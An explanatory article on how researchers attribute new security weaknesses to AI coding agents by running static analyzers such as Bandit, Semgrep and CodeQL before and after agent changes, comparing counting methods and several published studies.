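# Attributing new vulnerabilities to AI coding agents with static analysis

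## What a static analyzer reports about a code change

AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that read a software repository, edit its files and run commands, usually to fix a bug or add a feature that a person has described. As agents write more of the code that companies ship, researchers have tried to measure how often agents' edits make software less secure. Nobody can read tens of thousands of edits by hand, so researchers often use a static analyzer, a program that searches source code for suspected weaknesses without running it. They run the analyzer on the code before and after the agent's change, and attribute to the agent the security alerts that appear only in the second scan.

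People who use this method disagree about what to count. Some count every new alert. Others count an alert only if several analyzers agree on it and a person then judges it real. The strictest count only vulnerabilities that someone has demonstrated by running the program and triggering the flaw. The resulting counts can differ greatly. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) scanned the patches that an agent called SWE-agent had written for a set of 2,294 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests from real projects). Three analyzers produced 1,057 new alerts, but only four remained after the researchers required agreement between tools and inspected the remaining alerts by hand.

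### Commits, diffs and baselines

A repository holds a project's files and their history. Each commit is one saved state of the files. The diff between two commits lists the lines to delete and add to get from the earlier state to the later one. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project's main line, and other people can review its diff before accepting it. An agent diff is the set of file changes that an AI coding agent makes in one commit, patch or pull request. The baseline commit is the version of the repository that a researcher compares the changed version against.

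The number of new weaknesses researchers count can depend on whether they analyze each commit or each pull request. For example, an agent might make ten commits in a single pull request, adding an unsafe call in the third and deleting it in the seventh. Researchers who analyze each commit would count the call as a new weakness, while those who compare only the code before and after the pull request would not see it.

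Here is an invented agent diff. A web application lets people upload images, and a maintainer has asked an agent to add conversion to PDF. Conversion needs an external program, so the agent adds a small helper function to a file of utilities that already imports Python's `subprocess` module:

```diff
 import subprocess

+def run_command(cmd):
+    return subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)
```

The function `subprocess.run` starts another program. With `shell=True`, Python passes the text in `cmd` to the operating system's shell, which interprets it as if someone had typed it at a terminal. Some characters have a special meaning in the shell; a semicolon, for example, separates commands. The command `convert photo.png photo.pdf` does what the maintainer wanted. But if a stranger supplies the file name `photo.png; cat /etc/passwd`, the shell will also print the machine's list of user accounts.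 The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered weakness types, lists this flaw as CWE-78, OS command injection.

### One line, three situations

Whether the helper is dangerous depends on code outside the diff.

If the only caller of `run_command` is a build script that runs `run_command("git status")`, nobody outside the project controls the text, so the line is harmless. The Python manual has a similar example, in which `subprocess.run` passes the fixed string `exit 1` to a shell.

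Now suppose the project is a library, and any program that imports it can call `run_command`. The flaw is latent because no current caller passes in outside text, but a future one might. GitHub's *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input* warns that a programmer may pass a user's text to such a function without knowing that a shell will interpret it.

The risk is greater in the web application as the maintainer described it. The upload handler puts the file name from the visitor's request into a command and calls the helper, so anyone who can reach the site can run commands on the server.

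Security people distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, defines a weakness in *About CWE* as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Most of the definitions of vulnerability that NIST, the US standards agency, has collected add that an attacker could use the flaw to break the system's security policy. By these definitions, the library has a weakness and the web application has a vulnerability. Whether the build script has a weakness is debatable, because it contains the insecure construction but nothing dangerous ever passes through it.

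An alert is a static analyzer's report that a rule matched at a place in the code. Semgrep, one of the analyzers described below, calls an alert a "finding" and defines the term in its glossary to include breaches of coding conventions that have no bearing on security.

Somebody therefore has to decide when an alert counts as a weakness, and that decision can rest on a large assumption. Sajadi and colleagues assumed that attacker-controlled input could reach any function containing an alert. They kept the alert unless they saw adequate checking of the input along the way, and they name `shell=True` with function arguments as a case to keep. Under that rule, the helper is a confirmed vulnerability in both the library and the web application. It would be excluded only in something like the build script, because they excluded safe, fixed inputs in one-off scripts. This is a defensible way to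 review thousands of alerts without reconstructing the program around each one, but "confirmed" then means that a reviewer judged the danger plausible without anyone testing an attack.

### How Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL reach an alert

Sajadi and colleagues used three analyzers, and the helper function brings out how differently they work.

Bandit handles only Python. According to its documentation, it turns each file into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form of the program's text, and runs a set of plugins over the tree's nodes. A function call, for example, becomes a node with the function's name and arguments attached. The relevant plugin here is B602. Its source code first checks whether the call is to `subprocess.run` or one of four related functions, then whether it has a `shell` argument with anything other than an obviously false value. If both are true, it raises an alert.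 The severity is low if the command is a literal string, meaning text in quotes at the call itself, and high otherwise.

Bandit's B602 check bases severity on whether the command is a plain literal and does not trace where `cmd` comes from. It therefore reports the helper with high severity in the build script, the library and the web application. One of B602's own examples of a high-severity call inserts the fixed word `something` into an `ls` command. No attacker can alter that word, but the command is an expression instead of a plain literal.

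Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules use patterns that look like the code they match. The rule for the invented line is *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true*. It flags a call to any `subprocess` function with `shell=True`, unless the command is a literal string. It therefore doesn't flag `subprocess.run("git status", shell=True)`, whereas Bandit gives that call a low-severity alert. Semgrep's *Constant propagation* describes how the tool tracks whether a variable must hold a fixed value at a given point, and according to Semgrep, the pattern for literal strings matches such variables too. In the helper, `cmd` is a parameter with no fixed value, so the alert stands.

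Bandit and Semgrep both report the agent's line. The Semgrep rule's metadata lists Bandit's page on B602 as its source, so both tools are applying the same idea, and their agreement is little evidence that an attacker can reach the call.

Semgrep has a second kind of rule, for taint analysis, which does deal with where data comes from. Taint analysis rests on three notions:

- A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, such as the parameters of a web request.
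- A sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if untrusted data arrives there, such as running a shell command.
- A sanitizer is code that makes the data safe on the way, for example by escaping special characters.

The analyzer marks data from a source as tainted, follows the mark through assignments and operations, and reports an alert if tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer. In the sample rule in Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, data from `get_user_input()` goes to `html_output()` in two places. Semgrep reports only the place where the program doesn't call `sanitize_input()` first.

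Only the paid version of Semgrep tracks taint from one function into another. In the web application, the file name enters in the upload handler and reaches the shell in a different function, `run_command`, so a taint rule in the free version would not connect the two. The free version still reports the helper, but only through the cruder pattern rule. The engine also considers every potential path through the code, including paths that can never run, and Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* tells users to expect both false positives and false negatives.

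CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, focuses on tracking data through a program. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, it first extracts the source files into a database that contains the syntax tree, a graph of the order in which statements can run, and a graph of how data can move. It then runs queries against the database and turns the results into messages attached to places in the code. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that the nodes in the data flow graph are program elements that carry values, and that an edge means a value may pass from one node to the next. Taint tracking adds edges for cases where the value changes but still derives from the original, so if `name` is tainted, `"convert " + name` is too.

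A security query defines a set of source nodes, a set of sink nodes and, optionally, barriers, which act as sanitizers. It searches for a path from a source to a sink. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* lists a predefined class of sources for data from the network and a class for nodes that execute operating system commands. GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line* documents the standard query for command injection, which reports code that passes user input to a command.

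Unlike the pattern rules, CodeQL's standard query gives a result for the helper that depends on the program around it. In the build script, it reports nothing because there is no untrusted source. In the library, it also reports nothing, because there is only a parameter, which is not by itself network input. In the web application, it can report the complete path from the request to the file name, the assembled command, `cmd`, and finally `subprocess.run`, with the steps listed. If the agent instead had the handler choose from a fixed table of allowed commands, which is the design GitHub gives as its safe example, the path would break. Bandit and Semgrep would still report the helper.

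This apparently more precise answer depends on three conditions. First, the database must contain both the source and the sink of the path. If a researcher builds it from only the changed files and the upload handler is in an unchanged file, the database will lack the source.

The input must also be of a kind that CodeQL treats as untrusted. By default, this includes remote data such as web requests but not local files, command-line arguments, environment variables or databases, according to GitHub's *Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase* (2023). GitHub introduced a setting that adds these local sources for Java. According to GitHub's documentation, the standard setup later offered it for Java, Kotlin and C#, so Python is not covered. If the agent had put its helper in a command-line tool that takes the file name as an argument, the standard query would report nothing, even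 if an attacker could supply that argument.

What the analyzer reports also depends on which queries it runs. GitHub has a separate query for library functions that build a shell command from text supplied by an outside program. This query is only in the extended query suites, and GitHub rates its precision as medium, compared with high for the standard query. GitHub's *Module UnsafeShellCommandConstruction* specifies that the code must also assemble the command by joining or formatting strings. The agent's helper receives its command whole, so on its own it does not match. If the agent had written `subprocess.run("convert " + name, shell=True)` in a function that the library offers to other programs, the extended suites could report it, unless the code first escaped special characters in `name` with Python's `shlex.quote`, which the query accepts as a sanitizer.

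### Counting errors and counting changes

A correct alert is a true positive, and an incorrect one is a false positive. A real weakness that the analyzer misses is a false negative. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real weaknesses that the analyzer reports.

Whether an alert is correct depends on the definition of a true positive. Semgrep's glossary defines it as a piece of code that the rule "was intended to find". The rule for `shell=True` is intended to find calls like the one in the helper, so its alert on the build script is a true positive by this definition. A researcher counting vulnerabilities would call the same alert false. Two studies can therefore report different precision for the same tool on the same alerts without either being mistaken.

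Two more terms describe changes instead of alerts. The flag rate is the share of changes with at least one new alert before triage, which means inspecting each alert and keeping those judged real. The confirmed rate is the share of changes with at least one weakness that passed a stated form of validation. The invented counts below, for two agents, assume that every real weakness in their code is known.

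| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes | 100 | 100 |
| Lines added | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| New alerts | 20 | 40 |
| of these, true positives | 10 | 10 |
| of these, false positives | 10 | 30 |
| Real weaknesses without an alert (false negatives) | 10 | 15 |
| Changes with at least one new alert | 16 | 8 |
| Changes with at least one confirmed weakness | 8 | 5 |

On agent A's code, the analyzer has a precision of 50% (10/20) and a recall of 50% (10/20). On agent B's code, its precision is 25% (10/40) and its recall is 40% (10/25). The flag rate is 16% for A and 8% for B, and the confirmed rate is 8% for A and 5% for B.

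Whether agent A or agent B looks worse depends on the measure. B has twice as many alerts per change, 0.4 against 0.2, but only 4 alerts per thousand added lines to A's 10, because it writes much more code. B's flag rate is also half of A's, because its alerts are concentrated in a few changes. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. Alerts per change indicates how much reading a reviewer can expect, and the flag rate indicates how many pull requests will need a second look. Alerts per line describes the density of alerts in the code, which an agent can improve just by writing more verbose code.

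Precision is also easier to estimate than recall. A reviewer can estimate precision by checking the alerts, but measuring recall requires knowing about the weaknesses that produced no alert, and in a real repository usually nobody does.

The choice of unit also matters in real data. On the same test set, Sajadi and colleagues confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in patches from the agent OpenHands and 4 in patches from SWE-agent, a ratio of eleven to one. Counting the issues affected instead gives 11 and 4, a ratio below three to one. Three issues accounted for 35 of the 44 vulnerabilities, and for one of them OpenHands had produced a diff of more than 500,000 lines. That single diff would make OpenHands look far cleaner if vulnerabilities were divided by lines added.

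The number of alerts per hundred issues is also easy to mistake for the flag rate, the percentage of patches with at least one alert. In a test by the same researchers, Llama 3.3, a language model working without an agent's tools, wrote patches for 21,294 issues. The scans found 1,440 new alerts, or 6.8 per hundred issues. Because one patch can have several alerts, the flag rate is at most 6.8% and may be well below that. After the tool vote and manual review, 131 issues had at least one confirmed vulnerability, a confirmed rate of 0.6%.

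Alerts also don't correspond one-to-one with flaws. Bandit can report `subprocess.run("ls -l", shell=True)` twice, once for the shell and once, under rule B607, because the program's name lacks a full path. Semgrep's taint analysis reports only one trace even when tainted data can reach the sink by several routes. Counts by weakness type can add up to more than the number of vulnerabilities, because a tool can assign several CWE numbers to one alert. For example, the counts for the four most common types among the 135 confirmed Llama vulnerabilities add up to 149.

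### From isolated completions to existing repositories

Early studies of insecure AI-written code did not need a baseline. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes the best-known of them. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot short scenarios in C and Python, chosen because they were prone to common weaknesses, and found at least one vulnerability in about 40% of the snippets. Other researchers turned those scenarios into a collection of plain-language prompts called LLMSecEval. Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 of the prompts to seven AI tools and scanned the resulting Python with CodeQL, using a language model to check for some weakness types that CodeQL's queries did not find.

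In that design the model writes the whole program, so anything the analyzer finds comes from the model. This is like comparing the program with an empty file, on which every analyzer reports nothing. The snippets also suit taint analysis because the prompt often puts the source and the sink side by side. For example, one prompt asks for a web function that takes a name from the URL and opens the image file of that name. The version that Google's Gemini wrote let a visitor request any file on the machine, and the code that CodeQL analyzed contained the whole path from source to sink in a few lines.

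When an agent edits an existing repository, some of the alerts in a later scan may come from code that was already there. Suppose the utilities file already had five calls with `shell=True`, and the agent's helper adds a sixth. Bandit then reports six alerts, and a researcher who scanned only the finished code would attribute all six to the agent. That scan would also miss the repair if an agent had rewritten the five old calls safely, because they would no longer produce alerts. The researcher also needs to scan the baseline commit to tell which alerts the agent added or removed.

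## The case for counting alerts that appear after the change

Several groups have run differential scans, which compare code before and after a change, on hundreds or thousands of agent diffs and published the number of new alerts as their result, without checking whether each alert was real. They have good reasons for this.

The results of scanning AI-written files only once are hard to interpret, although a single scan would take less work. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub repositories in February 2024 for comments that credited an AI tool, such as "using ChatGPT", and ran CodeQL on 7,703 files. CodeQL reported 4,241 instances of CWE weaknesses, and 87.9% of the files had none. They treated code as AI-written starting from the line with the comment but set no end point, so if a person wrote the rest of the file by hand,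 its weaknesses are attributed to the AI tool.

Researchers using a differential scan don't have to guess where the AI's code begins and ends, as long as they know which commits or pull requests came from an agent. The project's version history records what each one changed.

The main argument for counting new alerts without reviewing them by hand is scale. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) scanned 302,579 commits that AI tools had written or helped to write. Reviewing each commit for ten minutes would take one person about 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. Checking only the 22,687 security alerts, at five minutes each, would still take about a year.

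Supporters also value reproducibility. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, chose Semgrep partly because it runs automatically and its scans are reproducible. Anyone who runs the same version of the tool with the same rules on the same commits should get the same alerts, whereas a second human reviewer may judge an alert differently. Rabbi and colleagues also wanted consistent detection across projects in many programming languages. The same rules apply to every change, whichever agent wrote it, so a reviewer's opinion of a particular agent can't affect the alerts. Whether the analyzer's mistakes cancel out when agents are compared depends on the tool.

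Alerts that nobody could exploit today may also be worth counting. Liu and colleagues describe a GitHub Copilot commit to the hysteria2 project that ran a `systemctl` command with `shell=True`. The command was a fixed string, so no attacker controlled it. Liu and colleagues still count such patterns as "security debt", because a later change could send untrusted input to the same call. A later commit removed `shell=True`, with security given as the reason in the commit message. Triage that discards every harmless alert would lose this kind of information. But many such calls will never change, and a plain count gives them the same weight as a flaw that lets any visitor run commands on a server.

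### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a baseline. For a single commit, the obvious choice is its parent, the commit just before it. For a pull request, Rabbi and colleagues used the last version of the project's main line before the agent's branch split off. The latest version of the main line would be a poor choice because it may include other developers' changes. If another developer removed an unsafe call from the main line while the agent was working, the agent's branch would still contain the call, and the researcher would wrongly attribute it to the agent.

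Next, the researcher scans both versions of the code with the same release of the tool and the same rules. If the second scan used a newer release with an extra rule, old code would produce new alerts. *SARIF support for code scanning* explains that GitHub's service for displaying scan results tracks the tool's version for this reason.

The researcher then has to match the two lists, because edits move code. If the agent adds its two-line helper above the five `shell=True` calls already in the utilities file, those calls all move down by two lines. A researcher who compared line numbers would probably count six new alerts and five removed ones, although the agent added one call and removed none. Liu and colleagues therefore treat two alerts as the same if they have the same rule and message and are on the same or nearby lines.

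After matching, the remaining step is to subtract the baseline alerts from the later ones. Let B be the alerts in the baseline, A the alerts after the change, and L the lines that the change added or edited. A ∖ B means the alerts in A that have no match in B.

- New alerts: N = A ∖ B
- Removed alerts: R = B ∖ A
- Net change: |A| − |B| = |N| − |R|
- New alerts on changed lines: N ∩ L, meaning the alerts in N that are on a line in L

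For the utilities file, |B| is 5, |A| is 6, |N| is 1 and |R| is 0. The new alert is on a line the agent added, so it also passes the line filter.

The subtraction must count identical alerts separately. If all six calls have identical text and the researcher matches alerts by rule and text alone, each version contains one distinct alert. As ordinary sets, A and B would be equal and N would be empty. This problem came up in a discussion of work by jamacku (2023) on identifying alerts by a hash, a short code computed from an alert's details. A developer, kdudka, objected that identical defects would get identical hashes, so GitHub would not detect when an update added another instance of a known defect. Pairing alerts one to one solves this, because five of the six are matched and one is left over.

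An optional line filter limits N to alerts in code that the agent touched. Without the filter, N includes alerts anywhere in the repository. This is useful when an agent's edit to one function makes an old line in another function dangerous, but it also includes alerts unrelated to the edit.

### What the scanners and the file format provide

Semgrep has most of the procedure built in. Its *CLI reference* describes the option `--baseline-commit`, which shows only the results that Semgrep does not find in the named commit. Semgrep scans the current code first, then switches to the baseline commit and scans that, according to its *March 2022* (2022) release notes. When it matches alerts, it ignores changes in indentation but treats the same code on two different lines as two alerts, according to the notes for another release. The option gives N but not R, so a researcher who also wants to credit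 an agent with repairs has to keep both full lists.

Bandit takes a saved report instead of a commit. The user scans the baseline, saves the report as JSON and passes it to a second scan with the option `-b`. Bandit's documentation recommends this for ignoring known alerts that the user considers harmless, such as a password written into a test. A researcher can use the same option to subtract every old alert, harmless or not.

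CodeQL's shortcut for pull requests, which GitHub calls diff-informed analysis, reports only alerts on lines that the pull request added or modified, according to GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI*. In the notation above, this is A ∩ L, and B is not subtracted. If an agent renames a variable on a line that was already unsafe, the old alert appears in A ∩ L but not in N.

Deletions cause the opposite problem. In GitHub's worked example, a group of edits that only removes a line produces no range of changed lines. So if an agent deletes the one line that checks a file name and adds nothing, diff-informed analysis reports no alert, even though untrusted input now reaches the shell unchecked. Liu and colleagues' filter has the same gap because it also keeps only alerts on changed lines.

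GitHub's own line filters also differ from each other. The filter in the guide to diff-informed analysis keeps an alert if any of its locations, or any location listed as related to it, overlaps a changed line. GitHub shows an alert from any scanner in a pull request's check results only if all of the alert's lines were added or edited. If an agent edited one line of a five-line function call, an alert on the whole call would pass the first filter but not the second.

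These details matter to researchers who download alerts from GitHub instead of running their own scans. Before May 2025, the program that runs CodeQL on GitHub returned every alert in the codebase for a pull request, and GitHub then displayed the relevant ones. GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025) announced that the program would return only new alerts within the changed code, as would API requests for a pull request's alerts. A dataset that spans the switch could therefore mix two definitions of a pull request's alerts. GitHub made the switch to speed up scans, and in June 2026 it extended its faster incremental scans to C, C++ and Go, and to CodeQL's command-line version (GitHub, 2026).

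CodeQL and Semgrep can save their results in a shared file format called SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. The current version dates from March 2020, according to *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023), published by the standards body OASIS. In the copy of the format's definition on SchemaStore, an alert can have a field called `baselineState` with one of four values. Alerts marked `new` make up N, and those marked `absent` make up R. The other two values, `unchanged` and `updated`, are for alerts that have a match in the earlier scan. Another field, `baselineGuid`, identifies the earlier scan used as the baseline.

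SARIF also has fields for matching alerts. A value in `fingerprints` is enough to identify an alert across scans, while the values in `partialFingerprints` only help identify it. The field `occurrenceCount` records how many times a scan found the same alert, so it can be used to count the six identical calls. SARIF leaves the method of matching to the tool, so two researchers who both use it can disagree about which alerts are new. In 2018 a message on the OASIS committee's mailing list described a program that first compared the files line by line to find code that had moved, then used partial fingerprints, such as the surrounding text, for the alerts still unmatched. GitHub uses one partial fingerprint, a hash linked to the alert's line, and matches alerts only if the rule and file path are unchanged.

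### Three large scans

Rabbi and colleagues started with the 1 August 2025 version of AIDev, a public dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five AI agents. They kept the 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). They then searched these for security terms such as "injection" and "path traversal" and used a language model to discard false matches, which left 675 pull requests related to security.

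Researchers ran Semgrep with its default rules on each pull request and its baseline. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) had at least one new alert. Those 104 had 853 new alerts in total, with a median of three and a maximum of 109 per request.

In this sample, a few pull requests affect the number of alerts much more than the flag rate. Fifteen rejected pull requests by Copilot had 289 alerts for slow regular expressions, 92 for command injection and 40 for passwords or keys written into the code. These 421 alerts are almost half of the 853. Without those fifteen requests, the number of alerts would have been at least 49% lower, but the flag rate would have fallen only from 15.4% to 13.5%.

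Liu and colleagues looked at individual commits. They found repositories in records of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026, and identified AI-written commits by traces such as an agent's account name or a line naming the agent as co-author. Like Rabbi's group, they excluded less popular repositories, in their case those with fewer than 100 stars. They analyzed only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and left out tests, documentation and code copied from other projects. They compared each commit with its parent and kept a new alert only if it was on a changed line.

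Semgrep checked for security problems, and two other tools checked general code quality. Of the 484,366 new issues they found, 22,687 were security alerts. These came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those analyzed. One rule, about file paths built with `path.join` or `path.resolve`, produced 8,677 of the security alerts, or 38%.

Because every alert is tied to a commit, Liu and colleagues could also check whether it persisted in later versions of the code. Of the 464,900 issues of all kinds they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. They also checked a small sample by hand. They did not compare agents with human programmers, because people often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to build a reliable set of human-only commits. The 1.7% is therefore not evidence that agents are more or less careful than people.

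Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 merged or closed pull requests that drew no comments. The requests, also taken from AIDev, were made to popular Python projects. OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,557 of them, so the overall result is essentially about Codex. The researchers ran an older version of Semgrep, with its security rules for Python, on the whole repository before and after each request. For rejected requests, they merged the changes into a local copy to see what the project would have looked like. The number of security alerts was the same before and after in 98.53% of cases.

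### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| | Rabbi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | AIDev, version of August 2025 | GitHub activity, January 2024 to March 2026 | AIDev |
| Changes scanned | 675 pull requests about security | 302,579 commits | 4,762 pull requests without comments |
| Languages | Many | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | Python |
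| Semgrep rules | Default | Security | Python security |
| Changed lines only | No filter described | Yes | No |
| Result | 15.4% with a new alert | 1.7% with a new alert | 98.53% with no net change |

The studies by Rabbi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues differ too much in design for their percentages to show that agents became nine times safer from the first dataset to the second.

The unit of counting accounts for part of the gap. The 675 pull requests contained 2,823 commit messages, or about four commits each. If every commit had an independent 1.7% chance of a new alert, about 7% of pull requests with four commits would contain at least one. Alerts probably cluster in certain pull requests, which would make the figure lower, but switching from commits to pull requests could still raise the flag rate considerably without any change in the code.

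The populations also differ. A pull request about command injection or path traversal is likely to touch code that runs commands or opens files, which most commits don't. Semgrep has many rules for such code. Tests may add to the difference, since an agent that repairs an injection flaw may deliberately write a test with a dangerous input. Liu and colleagues excluded test files, while Rabbi and colleagues don't mention doing so.

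The analyzer can find only what its rules cover, and the line filter then removes any new alert outside the changed lines. Nobody has published the 15.4% figure recalculated with the filter or the 1.7% figure without it, so how much each choice contributes to the difference is unknown.

None of the three results covers agents released after March 2026. The newest data, from Liu and colleagues, end that month, and the pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues scanned date from before August 2025.

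### Net and gross counts

The 98.53% from Hasan and colleagues is also a net figure, based on |N| − |R|, while Rabbi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give gross figures, based on N. The remaining 1.47%, about 70 pull requests, includes those in which the number of alerts went down.

The net change in alerts can be zero even when a pull request introduces a serious vulnerability. Suppose an agent removes a harmless `shell=True` call from a build script and, in the same pull request, adds one to the web application's upload handler that lets any visitor run commands on the server. The project had no exploitable flaw before the change and now has one, but Bandit reports the same number of alerts both times, so the net change is zero. Counting new and removed alerts separately gives one of each.

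A similar replacement appears in the results of Hasan and colleagues, though its cause is less clear. The requests produced almost no net change, but they introduced alerts for 48 weakness types and removed alerts for 49. Among the accepted requests from the agent Cursor, 9.80% introduced an alert for CWE-770, which covers programs that use resources such as memory without a limit. At least 93% of Cursor's accepted requests had no net change, so some must have both added and removed alerts.

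Exactly 9.80% of the same group also removed an alert for CWE-770. In most of the other groups too, equal shares of requests introduced and removed the most common weakness type. Hasan and colleagues checked these cases by hand and concluded that the agreement was probably a coincidence. Failed matching would also produce this pattern, because an old alert that moves and is not matched counts once as new and once as removed.

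The best argument for a net count is that it needs no matching. It requires only the total alerts after and before the change, |A| − |B|, and a failed match adds one to both the new alerts |N| and the removed alerts |R|, so the difference stays the same. A gross count can show that one weakness has replaced another, but only if the matching is good.

Publishing both N and R avoids much of this problem, provided that the researcher counts them by the same rule. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, which implies roughly 15,000 fixes. But they counted new alerts only on changed lines, and removed alerts on any line. An old alert that moved too far to be matched could therefore count as a fix without counting as new. If that happened often, the true ratio is higher than 1.5.

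## The case for agreement between tools and human review

On this view, a researcher should not attribute a vulnerability to an agent until the new alert has passed further checks. The main example is the study by Sajadi and colleagues. They used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from Python projects, each paired with the developer's fix. The developers' fixes let them apply the same checks to human and AI-written code.

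The checks greatly widened the gap between Llama 3.3's patches and the developers' patches for the same issues. Before the checks, Llama's patches had 1,440 new alerts and the developers' had 1,398, a difference of 3%. Afterwards, Llama's patches had 135 remaining vulnerabilities, about eleven times the developers' 12. The filtered counts are a fair comparison only if the checks treat both kinds of patch alike.

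### Three steps from alert to vulnerability

Sajadi and colleagues ran Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL on the code before and after each patch and pooled the new alerts. They kept a file in the study only if at least two of the three tools reported something new in it. A person then inspected each remaining candidate.

They voted by file instead of by line because two tools can report the same problem in different places. Their example is code that uses `marshal`, a Python module that converts objects to bytes and back. Semgrep's rule matches calls to the writing functions, `dump` and `dumps`, and the reading functions, `load` and `loads`. Bandit's check covers only the reading functions, according to OpenStack's *bandit.blacklists package*. If a file writes data on one line and reads it back on another, Bandit's check flags only the second line, so a vote by line would discard Semgrep's alert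 on the first.

Discarding the finding might do little harm in this case. The danger comes from reading bytes from an untrusted source, which is also the only risk described in the Semgrep rule's message, and the rule's metadata lists its confidence as low. The line that writes bytes in the example may not be new code, since the same line appears in an older Python library, in Debian's *forkedfunc.py*.

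Voting by file can also pass a file in which the tools found unrelated problems. If Bandit reports the `run_command` helper in the utilities file, and Semgrep reports only an outdated hash function 300 lines further down, the file passes although the tools agree on nothing in it. This is more likely in a long file, and Sajadi and colleagues acknowledge that larger or more heavily edited files have more chances to pass. The human reviewer can reject a wrong alert in a file that passed but never sees the files that failed.

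The reviewer assumed that an attacker's input could reach the function. Protections that could count as adequate included a list of allowed values, a length or range check, a check for special characters and a call to a dedicated sanitizer. The reviewer dropped alerts in test files, debugging scripts, copies of other projects' code and other files not meant to become part of the project.

The reviewer also considered what the code was for. SHA-1 is an old hash function that is no longer safe for cryptography, but many programs use it only to give a file a short identifier, and the reviewer dropped alerts about that use. The reviewer kept a Llama patch that compared passwords using MD5, another outdated hash function, because anyone who obtained the stored hashes could guess the passwords quickly. An analyzer that only looks for calls to weak hash functions cannot tell these uses apart.

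A reviewer's starting assumption can affect whether they confirm an alert, as with one OpenHands patch for a bug in how Django, a web framework, checks database constraints. The developer's fix removed the sort order from an expression before building the check. OpenHands instead wrote its own database query and put the names of database fields directly into the query's text. Bandit and Semgrep both reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker change a database query, and Sajadi and colleagues agree that a malicious field name could do this. But programmers normally write these names in the application's code, so visitors to most sites couldn't supply one. A reviewer who required a realistic route for the attacker might well have dropped this alert.

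### What survived

| Patches by | Issues | New alerts | After the vote | After review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 1,057 | 54 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 71 | 6 | 3 |

For OpenHands, 195 candidates passed the vote and 44 passed the review. The reviewer kept all five candidates from two other agents, three from AutoCodeRover and two from HoneyComb.

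The filters revealed a large difference between Llama and the developers, but removed one between SWE-agent and GPT-5.4 nano. SWE-agent's patches had about fifteen times as many new alerts as GPT-5.4 nano's for the same 2,294 issues, but after review the counts were four for SWE-agent and three for GPT-5.4 nano. This is the best evidence that raw alert counts can be a poor guide to which system writes safer code.

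The table overstates how many alerts the vote rejected. Sajadi and colleagues describe the 185 Llama candidates as 12.8% of the 1,440 alerts, but they also count their results in files. If each candidate is a file, it has at least two alerts, one from each tool that voted for it. The 185 files would then contain at least 370 of the 1,440 alerts, and the vote would have rejected at most 74% of them instead of 87%.

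The effects of the vote and the review also varied by system. The reviewer kept 73% of Llama's candidates and 71% of the developers', so the elevenfold difference already existed after the vote, when the counts were 185 and 17. The reviewer kept only 7% of SWE-agent's candidates and 23% of OpenHands'. The OpenHands share was low mostly because 122 of its 195 candidates were in test files, scripts for reproducing the bug, and leftover files from the agent's tools. The reviewer kept 60% of the other 73.

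All four agents date from 2024 or early 2025, so these counts are weak evidence about the agents people use in late 2026. GPT-5.4 nano is a 2026 model, but the researchers tested it without an agent's tools.

### Two tools with the same idea

Suppose that three tools each report a given file with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that at least two of them report it is 3p² − 2p³. If each tool wrongly reports 10% of safe files, a majority vote wrongly reports only 2.8% of them. If each tool also reports half of the files that have a real weakness, the vote still reports half of those, so voting would remove most of the false alarms without missing more weak files than a single tool does.

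If two of the tools use the same patterns and always report the same files, they make the same mistakes and together have a majority. The vote then wrongly flags 10% of safe files, as many as either of those tools would alone.

Bandit and Semgrep can come close to this. In 2021 GitLab, a code-hosting company, was replacing Bandit with Semgrep in its security scanner and wanted to keep the same results. According to GitLab's *Assemble semgrep bandit ruleset with 100% coverage w.r.t. original bandit analyzer (baseline)*, about 47% of Bandit's rules had only a partial equivalent, or none, in Semgrep's existing set of Bandit-style rules. Its developers set out to fill every gap.

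Hardaway (2021), in *Python static analysis comparison*, ran Bandit and GitLab's Semgrep rules on Zulip, an open-source chat program, and found that they reported mostly the same lines. The differences Hardaway describes came from details of the patterns, such as GitLab's password rule missing variable names with "SECRET" in capitals, which Bandit caught. Semgrep also offers a pack of 17 rules, modelled on Bandit, that covers `eval`, MD5, SHA-1 and `pickle`, another Python module that is unsafe for untrusted data.

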